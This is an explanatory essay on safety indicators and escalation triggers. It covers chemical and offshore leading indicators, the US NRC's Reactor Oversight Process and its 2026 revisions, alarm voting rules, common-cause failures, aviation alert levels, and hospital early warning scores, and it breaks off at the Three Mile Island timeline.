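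These findings can be consistent with each other. Imagine 100 installations that together have two major close calls a year. A regulator puts the 20 with the worst survey scores on a watch list. Suppose a close call is four times as likely at each of those 20 as at each of the rest. The yearly chance is then 5% at each installation on the list and 1.25% at each of the other 80, which gives an average of one close call a year in each group. The regulator would miss half of the close calls, and in a typical year 19 of the 20 installations on the list would have none.

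A researcher with enough data would report this fourfold difference as a strong finding. It would also justify extra inspections at the 20 installations, because inspections cost little compared with a blowout. It would be a very poor basis for shutting the installations down, however, so the survey could be used as a slow trigger but not as a fast one.

The technical indicators have been tested less than their popularity suggests. CCPS surveyed its member companies in 2013 for its *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, and 41 of the 43 that replied used leading indicators, with between three and 28 each. CCPS nevertheless described the industry as still "experimenting and discovering". The indicators that companies said were most effective included following up on audits, inspecting critical equipment on time, reporting near misses and counting how often safety systems had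 to act. These are the opinions of experienced people who had chosen the measures themselves, and CCPS did not check them against later accidents. An indicator can also be effective in the companies' sense without predicting accidents, for example if managers who see a list of overdue inspections get them done.

Swuste and colleagues were harsher in their 2019 review, which found little published empirical research on process safety indicators. They argued that if leading and lagging indicators were two stages of the same process, the two should be logically connected, and that nobody had demonstrated such a connection. They also saw no conclusive evidence linking safety culture to how safe a company is. The Norwegian leak studies are some evidence of such a link, but correlations on a few dozen platforms don't settle it. The case for monitoring barriers still rests mainly on engineering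 rather than statistics. For example, a tank with a broken overfill switch is more likely to overflow. It remains uncertain whether the indicators companies collect accurately measure the condition of such barriers.

### How leading measures go wrong

Many Tier 4 measures are counts of safety activity, the kind of measure Hopkins trusted least. In one of CCPS's examples of near misses, workers found the shipping cover still on a rupture disc, a thin plate that should burst when pressure gets too high. A count of completed jobs would have included the disc's installation as a success.

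The remedy, as Hopkins argued, is to measure whether the safeguard works. In AIChE's tank example, the share of overfill switches that pass their tests is a better indicator than the share of inspections done on time, which the tier scheme offers for the same tank. But people can improve test results too. If a crew greases a stiff valve before testing it, the valve will pass, though it might have stuck in an emergency the day before. Companies should therefore record the result of the first attempt, before anyone services the equipment. Havtil suggests that barrier results in Norway may have improved partly because companies pay more attention to testing. The extra attention is welcome, but it makes the trend harder to interpret.

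Rewards create a different problem, because when a manager's bonus or a company's reputation depends on a number, people have a reason to improve it by whatever means is easiest. The regulator Havtil asks offshore workers whether they feel pressure not to report injuries or incidents that might "mess up the statistics". They reported less pressure in 2025 than in 2023, but Havtil evidently thinks it is common enough to keep asking about.

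Companies can keep leading indicators out of bonus schemes, but managers will then care about them less. In Norway, Havtil publishes company results under codes and tells each company only its own code, so managers can see where they stand without public embarrassment. Vinnem now wants Havtil to publish a broader index for each of the larger operators to show which ones need to improve. He has reason to be impatient after ten years with little or no progress. But once the public can identify a company, its managers have more to gain from lenient tests and missing reports. It seems safer for the regulator to know which company is which and check the raw test records, while the public sees only the codes.

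Near-miss reports are the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported. CCPS treats a rise in reports as a warning of worse to come, but as a good sign when a reporting programme is new. Suppose a plant has 200 near misses in a year and workers report one in five, giving 40 reports. The managers then stop punishing people who report, and they repair the equipment that caused the most trouble. The next year there are 100 near misses and workers report three in five, giving 60 reports. A trigger set at 50 reports would go off in the second year but not the first, even though near misses had halved.

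Some companies told CCPS that workers at certain sites still held back reports because they associated them with discipline. CCPS expected this to change slowly, as managers showed that they were looking for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame. Because a trigger has to work before then, it should use events that a machine records even if no one reports them, such as a relief valve opening or an automatic shutdown. Reports from workers are still useful for events that instruments don't detect, such as a truck backing into a wellhead, which is one of CCPS's examples.

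Too few near-miss reports can also be a trigger for escalation. CCPS advises companies to check that they have far fewer Tier 1 events than near misses. If a site has had two large leaks in a year and its workers have reported only three near misses, the regulator should treat the low number of reports as a reason to visit, not as reassurance.

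## How does the US nuclear regulator decide which plants to watch more closely?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has used a formal trigger for closer oversight, the Reactor Oversight Process, since April 2000. The process assigns colours to measurements and inspectors' findings, and the colours determine how closely the NRC watches each reactor. It works over months, unlike the emergency action levels that lead a plant to declare an emergency. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

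### From a shutdown to a colour

Companies report performance indicators to the NRC every quarter, including the reliability of backup power and the share of key emergency staff who have recently taken part in a drill. The rest of the evidence comes from findings by NRC inspectors, at least two of whom are based at each site. According to a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a lapse can become a finding only if the company failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause.

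Each indicator and finding gets a colour. Green means very low safety significance, followed by white, yellow and red as the significance rises.

One of the simplest indicators counts unplanned scrams. A scram is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, either automatic or by an operator, and it can put demands on the plant's safety systems. The NRC adjusts the count for the time the reactor was "critical", meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction:

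rate = (unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000) ÷ critical hours in those quarters

A typical plant is critical, meaning its reactor is sustaining a chain reaction, for about 7,000 hours a year. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, the indicator for unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) is white above 3.0 per 7,000 critical hours, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0.

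A reactor that runs for all 8,760 hours of a year and has three scrams has a rate of 2.4, which is green. A fourth scram raises the rate to 3.2, which is white, and an eighth makes it yellow. The reactor would need 32 scrams, or one every 11 days, to reach red. Fewer running hours raise the rate, so three scrams in 6,000 hours give 3.5, which is also white. Something similar happened at the Callaway plant in Missouri, which had three unplanned scrams in the last nine months of 2020 and ran for fewer hours than normal. GlobalSpec reported that the NRC responded by increasing its oversight.

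The gap between white and red reflects how the NRC chose the thresholds. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the line between green and white so that 95% of reactors were on the green side, and based the higher thresholds mostly on risk. At first, a white indicator therefore meant that a plant was doing worse than nearly all the others, not necessarily that it was dangerous.

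Even the white threshold is hard to reach. If a reactor runs all year, averages one unplanned scram a year, and its scrams happen independently, it will have the four or more needed to cross the threshold in only about 2% of years. If its average doubles to two, that rises to about 14%. The indicator therefore gives few false alarms, but in any one year it would miss about six in seven reactors whose scram rate had doubled in this way.

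### From colours to columns

The NRC uses the colours to place each plant in one of five columns in a table called the action matrix. Plants in Column 1 get only the standard inspections. Those in Column 2 get an extra inspection, and those in Column 3, "Degraded Performance", get a more demanding one. Column 4 is for more serious or repeated problems. Column 5 is for plants whose performance is unacceptable, which the NRC can order to shut down.

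Until 2026, several minor problems could together move a reactor to a higher column. Suppose a reactor had a white indicator for scrams, and inspectors then issued one white finding for a faulty backup generator and another for a badly maintained pump. The first two whites would have left it in Column 2, but the third would have moved it to Column 3. The NRC changed this rule in 2026, as its *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) had recommended.

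| Inputs in one performance area, such as reactor safety | Column before the change | Column now |
|---|---|---|
| All green | 1 | 1 |
| One white finding, which the company identified itself | 2 | 1, with a follow-up inspection |
| One or two other whites | 2 | 2 |
| Three other whites | 3 | 2 |
| One yellow | 3 | 3 |
| One red, or more than one yellow | 4 | 4 |

A plant can stay under extra oversight even after a performance indicator returns to green. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), if this happens before the NRC has completed its extra inspection, a finding of the indicator's previous colour takes the indicator's place.

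Few plants move far across the table. The NRC put five of the country's 95 reactors in Column 2 for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). Between 2016 and mid-2025, only two plants moved to Column 3.

### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to keep the fuel from overheating.

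Davis-Besse's performance indicators had been green. One of them tracks leaks from the cooling system, but the NRC defines it by "identified" leakage, meaning leaks that staff have already traced to a source, and nobody had traced this one. Leakage from unknown sources had risen at the plant, but it was still well below the limit in the plant's licence.

Staff had also seen rust-coloured deposits on the head in 2000, and filters in the building's radiation monitors kept clogging. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that NRC inspectors had known of some of these signs without recognising what they meant. Both the indicators and the inspections therefore failed at Davis-Besse, which counts against relying on either one alone.

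The NRC could also have acted sooner. Its staff were worried about cracked nozzles at similar plants and wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC's chairman disputed that. Either way, the staff were negotiating the date case by case, with no threshold set in advance for requiring a shutdown.

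The GAO reviewed the oversight process again in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). It found that fewer than 1% of the indicator reports from 2001 to 2005 were worse than green and recommended that the NRC consider adding indicators of safety culture.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) later tested whether surveys could provide one. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, they compared survey answers from 2,876 workers at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all those in the country, with the NRC's indicators and other records. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better on several measures at around the same time, but the evidence that scores predicted later performance was weaker. The correlations were modest and varied between measures. With 63 sites, a correlation must exceed about 0.25 to be statistically significant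 by the usual test, and a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% of the variation between sites. Like the Norwegian surveys of safety climate, such a survey could guide inspections but would be a poor basis for moving a plant to another column.

### Measured performance or inspection

The nuclear industry wants the NRC to rely more on plants' results and to inspect them less. *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, points out that most inspections find only problems of very low significance. About 11 of the 49 standard inspection procedures account for 80% of violations. The institute proposed cutting the number of procedures by 70% and ending white findings. For new reactor designs with lower risks, it would replace resident inspectors with periodic visits and indicators that the companies report continuously.

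The NRC's own records support the claim that plants have improved. Its annual count of accident precursors has fallen by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many scrams a year as in the programme's first five years. The average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

The last figure is harder to interpret than it looks. According to the NRC, every indicator that left green in the later decade involved sudden disruptions to plant operation, such as scrams. The indicators for radiation, emergency preparedness and leaks from the cooling system therefore stayed green at every plant for ten years. Every plant may have done well on them, or the thresholds may be too loose to detect a decline. Davis-Besse is a reason not to assume that every plant did well.

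Critics of the cuts argue that inspectors find problems that companies miss. An NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, that some of these had been "significant safety findings". The NRC's review of 84 findings worse than green from 2015 to 2024 partly supports this argument. About 65% were identified through equipment failures, event follow-up or resident inspectors' checks on how companies fix problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

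A low number of findings also can't show what would happen without inspections. Companies may keep their equipment in good order partly because they expect someone to check it. All the evidence of improvement comes from a period when the NRC inspected each site for about 2,000 hours a year.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks" (Executive Order 14300). In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already asked for more efficient inspections.

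The NRC's staff responded in June 2025 by proposing to stop adding up white findings. They argued that each one reflects a limited risk and should get a limited response. They also cited the fact that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated whites since 2015. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell suggested that this record might instead mean the programme was working as intended. Crowell's argument is more convincing. If the rule had moved no plant in ten years, it had also caused no extra inspections, so abolishing it would save very little.

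The staff also proposed to stop counting white findings that companies identify themselves, which they estimated at about a fifth of the total. This would give companies a reason to look for faults, much as protecting workers from punishment encourages them to report near misses. But it also weakens the case for the other change. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* notes that three white findings might be a better sign of decline once the self-identified ones no longer count.

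The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners supported ending the practice of adding up whites, while Crowell and Marzano did not. Nieh, who supported the change, wrote in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program" and expressed confidence that resident inspectors would notice a decline. They may well notice, but the NRC created the process to rely less on individual judgement, and an inspector's worry alone doesn't move a plant to another column. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) made both changes official on 26 January, and the NRC added them to the inspection manual in May (NRC, 2026).

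The staff had meanwhile planned to develop better indicators and then cut inspections in the areas that the new indicators covered. They dropped the work on indicators soon after starting but went ahead with the inspection cuts. Industry representatives had told them that the NRC already had access to enough plant data, and the staff concluded that a wholesale revision of the indicators would bring less benefit than they had expected.

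| Type of inspection | Hours per site per year before | Hours proposed in February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Checks on indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

Some of the deepest proposed cuts are to emergency preparedness and security, even though inspections in both areas had produced findings worse than green. The security figures come from a companion proposal. The staff also recommended spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, which damaged Davis-Besse, but leaving the rest of that inspection largely unchanged. They cited the industry's performance and a survey of inspectors.

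The commissioners approved the staff's plan, with amendments, on 25 March 2026 in a second memorandum also called the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had proposed reducing engineering inspections from an average of 280 hours a year to 175, but the commissioners asked for 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. They also kept a team inspection that checks whether companies find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work. It will take place every three years instead of every two, with a smaller team.

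A less visible change narrows what counts as a finding. Inspectors could previously record a green finding for a fault that might cause trouble later. The new rules require "some actual impact", such as an unplanned scram or a safety system that doesn't work. Companies must still correct lesser faults, but inspectors will treat them as minor and won't normally document them as findings. A pump that is losing its safety margin but still works, for example, would no longer produce a finding. The change makes judgements more consistent, as the staff intended, but it also makes findings a more lagging indicator.

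The NRC also uses the number of findings as an early sign. It looks for a wider weakness when a plant has at least 20 findings involving human performance in a year, or 12 involving how it identifies and fixes problems. Fewer green findings will make those thresholds harder to reach unless the NRC lowers them, and the commissioners have asked the staff to re-examine them.

The industry also wants to remove an indicator. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argued on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute that the NRC should stop separately counting scrams with complications, which require extra action from operators. Riti objected that this count confirms known problems rather than giving early warning, and that the NRC already counts and inspects every scram. That is largely true, but the two indicators can produce different ratings. Two complicated scrams in a full year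 turn the separate indicator white, while the overall scram rate would be only 1.6, which is green.

Further changes are likely. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists a proposed rule, published in July under the executive order, that covers safety oversight along with licensing and siting. The NRC plans to finish reviewing the effects of the inspection cuts by December 2028, and the commissioners have said the staff can readjust the programme if safety declines significantly. With fewer inspection hours and fewer recorded faults, the first clear evidence of such a decline may be a rise in scrams or equipment failures.

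## Is it better to act on one signal or on several?

The NRC's old practice of moving a plant to Column 3 after three whites was a *k*-out-of-*n* rule, which triggers action when at least *k* of *n* signals appear. The American emergency rules that count failed barriers around nuclear fuel are similar. An operator could instead act on one chosen signal, on any of several, or only when all of them appear. It could also use a weighted score, which gives each signal points for its importance and triggers action when the total reaches a threshold.

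### What three alarms can do

In a hypothetical plant, 1% of operating periods are dangerous. The plant has three alarms, each of which sounds in 80% of dangerous periods and 5% of safe ones. The alarms err independently, so within either kind of period, an error by one alarm doesn't change the chance that another errs.

Out of 10,000 periods, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. A single alarm sounds in 80 of the dangerous periods and 495 of the safe ones, so only 14% of its warnings are real. With three independent alarms, the chance that at least two sound is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 0.896, in a dangerous period and 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007, in a safe one.

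| Rule | Dangers caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 safe periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Any of three | 99 | 1,412 | 7% |
| Two of three | 90 | 72 | 56% |
| All three | 51 | 1 | 98% |

Acting when any one of three alarms goes off catches 19 more dangers than relying on a single alarm, but nearly triples the false alarms. Requiring all three almost eliminates false alarms but misses half the dangers. Requiring two of the three catches more dangers than a single alarm and produces fewer false alarms, which is the main argument for combining signals.

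The number of alarms sounding is more informative than whether a rule has been met. The probability of danger is 98% if all three sound, 35% if exactly two do, and 0.7% if only one does. The last figure is lower than the 1% the operator started with because two silent alarms are stronger evidence of safety than one sounding alarm is of danger. Most of the time when the any-of-three rule is met, only one alarm has sounded.

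Counting works well when the signals are equally good. When they aren't, better ones should get more points. If a signal catches a share *s* of dangers and gives a false alarm in a share *f* of safe periods, and the signals are independent, the right number of points is proportional to

log [ *s*(1 − *f*) ÷ *f*(1 − *s*) ]

If two alarms each catch 80% of dangers, but one sounds in 0.1% of safe periods and the other in 5%, the first should get about twice as many points.

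### Voting in reactor shutdown systems

Automatic shutdown systems routinely use these rules. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, lists the arrangements that process plants commonly use for their sensors: one out of one, one out of two, two out of two, and two out of three. Designers choose between them based on how the equipment fails, how much safety they need, and how much a needless shutdown would cost.

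Reactors have similar systems. One American design shuts the reactor down if two of the three level sensors on any steam generator show too little water, or if two of four sensors show low pressure in the cooling system. For one measure of neutron flux, a single high reading out of two is enough. The design usually requires two sensors to agree that a quantity is out of range, so that one faulty sensor can't stop the reactor. But it requires only one quantity to be out of range, since low water is dangerous even when the pressure is normal.

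A broken sensor changes how a two-out-of-three voting rule works. If one sensor sticks in the "danger" position, either of the others can cause a shutdown alone, and in the worked example false alarms would rise from 0.7% of safe periods to nearly 10%. If it sticks in the "safe" position, the other two must agree to cause a shutdown, and the system would catch 64% of dangers instead of 90%. Voting gives maintenance staff time to repair a sensor, but the failure still has to be detected.

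It doesn't eliminate needless shutdowns either. Idaho National Laboratory found that trips of the protection system were the second most common kind of reactor trip in the period it studied, after problems with the water supply to the steam system, and looked for ways to reduce the spurious ones.

### When signals share a cause

All of this depends on the signals' errors being independent. When signals share a cause, their agreement is weaker evidence. One power fault can set off three alarms, and one technician can miscalibrate all three. One budget cut can lead to late inspections, overdue repairs and poor training, and one flawed AI model can cause a cluster of incidents.

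Suppose a fifth of each alarm's errors, both false alarms and misses, come from causes that affect all three alarms at once. Each alarm's error rates stay the same, but all three now sound together in about one in 100 safe periods, compared with one in 8,000 if the alarms were independent.

| Rule | Independent errors: caught / real | One-fifth of errors shared: caught / real | All errors shared: caught / real |
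|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80% / 14% | 80% / 14% | 80% / 14% |
| Any of three | 99% / 7% | 96% / 7% | 80% / 14% |
| Two of three | 90% / 56% | 89% / 38% | 80% / 14% |
| All three | 51% / 98% | 56% / 36% | 80% / 14% |

The strictest rule, which requires all three alarms, loses the most. An operator who followed it to be sure would now be wrong about two times in three. If the alarms share all their errors, three provide no more information than one.

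Koshy, of the NRC, described a reactor event in which an electrical fault disabled two of the plant's safety power supplies for 22 minutes. An unrelated failure kept the backup gas turbines from starting. The control logic then held relief valves open because two supplies had lost power, which reduced the cooling available to the core.

Software creates a similar problem, because identical programs contain identical mistakes. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2021) accepted that moving from analogue to digital controls can introduce common-cause failures. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* gives reviewers guidance on assessing hidden defects of this kind. Similarly, a fourth leading indicator from the same maintenance database adds little compared with a physical test of the valves by an outside crew.

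### Aviation's alert levels

When indicators are rates rather than alarms, someone has to decide when each rate is too high before they can be combined. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, suggests a statistical method for this in its *Safety Management Manual* (4th edition, 2018). ICAO still lists this edition but has since expanded the material on data analysis in a separate *Safety Intelligence Manual*.

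One method sets alert levels at one or more standard deviations (a measure of how widely the figures vary) above an indicator's recent average. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 over four years. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Reaching a higher level can require more urgent action by more senior managers.

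If an airline's monthly figures followed a bell curve, chance alone would push an indicator above the first level about twice a year and above the second about once every four years. An airline that reacted to any one of ten independent indicators (an any-of-*n* rule) would get two or three false alarms a year at the second level.

Another weakness of the formula is that bad years make it more lenient. If the rate in ICAO's example jumped to 6, it would exceed all three levels. But if the airline recalculated from the latest four years, the average would be 3.6, the standard deviation 1.4 and the second level about 6.5. A second year at 6 would then exceed only the first level. According to the manual, a volatile history usually gives a more lenient threshold. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping the baseline fixed unless there is a stated reason to change it.

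ICAO doesn't require a trigger for every indicator. According to its manual, triggers suit purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, better than systems that depend on people. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Development of as SMS Manual*, updated in 2025, makes a similar distinction. It sets alert levels of one, two or three standard deviations for incident rates, which are lagging measures, but gives only the word "Consideration" for leading measures such as audit findings and voluntary hazard reports.

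A standard deviation also shows only how unusual a figure is. An unusual number of lost suitcases could trigger the same alert level as an unusual number of engine failures, although the two call for different responses.

### What a false alarm is worth

The missing element is cost. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avert, and *p* the probability that the accident will happen if nobody acts. Acting costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, while doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. The operator should therefore act when

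*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose that stopping the pump at the storage tank costs $10,000 in delays and would avert a $5 million fire. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of a fire is above 0.2%, so one alarm is enough, even if the other two are silent. Suppose also that evacuating the neighbours costs $1 million and would avert $20 million in harm. Evacuating is worthwhile only if the probability is above 5%, so the operator should wait for a second alarm. Different responses can require different numbers of alarms, which is a good reason to have several levels of escalation.

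*L* includes only the loss that action can still prevent. Waiting for another signal raises *p*, but it may also shrink *L* because it leaves less time to act. An early, doubtful sign of corrosion can justify a repair that would be pointless once the tank has begun to leak, even though the operator would then be certain of the danger.

When the possible harm is severe, much weaker evidence can justify acting. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of acting, the operator breaks even with 999 false alarms for every real one. The case for acting is stronger still when the harm is irreversible, because managers can end a needless shutdown once they have more evidence, but they can't undo a death. *Rationale and impact*, from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, applies similar reasoning to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NICE's committee made strong recommendations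 about who is most at risk, despite evidence of very low certainty, because the recommendations might save lives.

If the possible loss is large enough, though, this argument justifies acting without any signal, which makes the signals useless. In the worked example, a loss more than about 10,600 times the cost of acting would justify stopping the plant even when all three alarms were silent. Anyone who believes the loss is that large should question whether to run the plant at all.

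The cost rule also assumes that people keep responding to alarms. Each false alarm may make them slower to react to the next, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. The any-of-three rule catches 99% of dangers if staff act on every alarm, but 89% if they learn to ignore one in ten, slightly less than a two-of-three rule that they always obey. The cost of a false alarm should therefore include the damage it does to later responses, which is hard to estimate and can easily be left out.

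### One extreme vital sign or several mild ones

Hospitals have tested combination rules on far more data than any chemical plant could collect. In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for seven measurements, including pulse, temperature and breathing rate. Most score from 0 to 3, depending on how abnormal they are. The college told nurses to call a doctor when the total reached 5, or when any single measurement scored 3.

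A patient who takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has slightly low blood oxygen, a pulse of 105 and a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point each) reaches a total of 5 without any extreme reading. Another patient, who takes 26 breaths a minute but is otherwise normal, scores only 3 but still triggers a call under the single-sign rule.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, compared a high total score with a single extreme sign as triggers for a call, using 942,887 sets of readings from a hospital in Portsmouth, England. Patients with a total of 5 had about four times the risk of death, cardiac arrest or unexpected admission to intensive care within 24 hours as patients whose total of 3 came from one extreme sign. Adding the single-sign rule to the total would have raised calls from 220 to 307 a day,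 and bad outcomes preceded by a call from 2.99 to 3.08 a day.

That is roughly 1,000 extra calls for each extra outcome detected, compared with about 74 calls per outcome under the total alone. The combined rule looks reasonable on average, and you can see how little the extra calls achieve only by comparing it with the simpler rule. The extra calls might still be worthwhile if each took a few minutes and some saved lives. But a ward has a limited number of doctors, and extra calls take them away from sicker patients.

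The study may understate the risk of a single extreme sign. Nurses could call for help whenever they were worried, and one alarming reading is easier to notice and treat than several mild ones, so some patients may have avoided a bad outcome. One extreme sign, a temperature of 35°C or below, did carry a higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5.

Counting abnormal signs worked almost as well as scoring each one by severity. In *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015), Jarvis and colleagues gave each abnormal sign one point, however extreme it was, and triggered a call when the total reached three out of seven. This rule warned of 93.1% of bad outcomes, against 92.6% for the full score, but it triggered 15% more often. Where nurses add up scores on paper, the simpler rule's fewer mistakes might make up for the extra calls.

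Many American and Australian hospitals call an emergency team when any one vital sign is extreme. In *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016) tested 44 such sets of criteria on 2.2 million sets of readings. They compared them with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for several signs. Some of the 44 caught more bad outcomes than a NEWS total of 7, the level at which the Royal College of Physicians recommends calling a team, but all of those gave more false alarms. NEWS could match the share of outcomes detected by any of the 44 while triggering fewer calls.

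The same group wrote all three papers, using data from the hospital where researchers had developed NEWS's predecessor, and several members had ties to the company that sold the hospital's monitoring software. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) provides more independent evidence, comparing six scores over 362,926 stays in seven American hospitals. At a threshold of 5, NEWS flagged about half of the readings that came within a day of death or transfer to intensive care, and 9.5% of its alarms were real. Raising the threshold to 7 reduced the share of these readings it flagged to 32%, increased the share of alarms that were real to 19%, and cut the typical warning time from 31 hours to 8.

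eCART, a machine-learning score, gave just over half as many alarms as NEWS did at a threshold of 5, when set to catch about the same share of these readings. Of eCART's alarms, 17% were real. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Another AI score, the Epic Deterioration Index, did worse than NEWS, so complicated weights are not always better than simple ones.

In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) defended acting on a single sign. At their hospital near Chicago, any one of 14 signs brings a team to the bedside within ten minutes. Of 182 calls, only 10 involved patients whose National Early Warning Score totaled 7 or more, yet doctors moved 122 of the patients to a higher level of care.

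This comparison can't settle the question because it includes only patients who had already triggered the single-sign system, so it leaves out anyone NEWS would have caught and that system missed. Nearly half of the signs that set off the calls, including general concern about the patient, are not in NEWS, so the result may support measuring more things rather than acting on one. The hospital's low rate of cardiac arrests, 0.8 per 1,000 admissions, is based on three cases. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000, which overlaps with the rates at other veterans' hospitals.

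For suspected sepsis, NICE uses both a total score and single signs. *Evaluating risk of severe illness or death in acute healthcare settings* sets the level of risk from the total on NEWS2, a later version of the score. If one sign scores 3 and a medical review finds that the infection probably caused it, staff raise the risk by at least one level. NICE's committee kept this rule "despite the lack of evidence", relying on clinical experience. *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), a draft for consultation, retains it. Requiring a review is a sensible compromise because a doctor can rule out a harmless explanation before the patient is treated as high risk.

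Better detection helps patients only if someone responds. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) noted in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* that the score can produce more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days, and that staff often fail to escalate even in hospitals with established emergency teams. Alarm fatigue is a plausible reason, though some of those patients may already have been receiving all the treatment doctors thought appropriate. Gazmuri and colleagues cite a 2021 Cochrane review that found warning scores and emergency teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths.

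A large trial has since given a more encouraging result. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* describes how Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced a sepsis alert at different times on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with 60,055 patients. According to the medical publisher NEJM, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor when the patient met at least two of three criteria. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alert. The trial compared the alert with no alert, so it doesn't show that two out of three was the best rule.

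### From hospital wards to rare accidents

The hospital studies support combining signals and show that designers should judge an extra trigger by the extra alarms it causes. Their numbers don't carry over to industrial accidents, because an operator of chemical plants may never see a major one. The hospital researchers had more than 2,000 stays with bad outcomes to learn from, and in the second Portsmouth dataset, 0.8% of readings came within a day of such an outcome, close to the 1% in the worked example.

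At a rate of one accident per 1,000 plant-years, a plant has about a 1 in 52,000 chance of an accident in any week. With the same three independent alarms, that probability would rise to only 0.1% if only two sounded, and to 7% if all three did. Suppose the accident would cost $2 billion, an extra inspection costs $100,000, a shutdown costs $10 million, and either would prevent the accident. The inspection is worthwhile if the probability of an accident is above 0.005%, and the shutdown if it is above 0.5%, so two alarms would justify an inspection and three would justify a shutdown.

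If the alarms share a fifth of their errors, however, the probability when all three sound together would be only about 0.1%. The inspection would still be worth its cost, but the shutdown would not. For rare accidents, the decision to stop work can therefore depend on how many errors the signals share, but a plant that has never had a major accident has no record of how its alarms behave before one.

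## How does a nuclear plant decide that it has an emergency?

Nuclear plants have had few major accidents to learn from, so engineers work out the physical steps by which fuel overheats and radioactive material escapes, and set a trigger for each step. When a crew sees that a trigger's conditions have been met, it must declare an emergency within minutes. The NRC created the current American scheme after an accident in which the crew took almost three hours to declare an emergency.

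### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in its cooling system but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut while cooling water escaped through it.

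| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | The feedwater pumps stop, the reactor shuts down and the relief valve sticks open |
| 4:02 | Emergency cooling pumps start automatically; operators soon cut the flow, believing there is too much water |
| About 6:00 | The water falls below the top of the fuel, which begins to overheat |
| 6:22 | An operator closes a backup valve, which stops the leak |
| Shortly before 7:00 | The crew declares a site emergency |
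| 7:02 | The plant calls the state's emergency agency |
| 7:24 | The station manager declares a general emergency |
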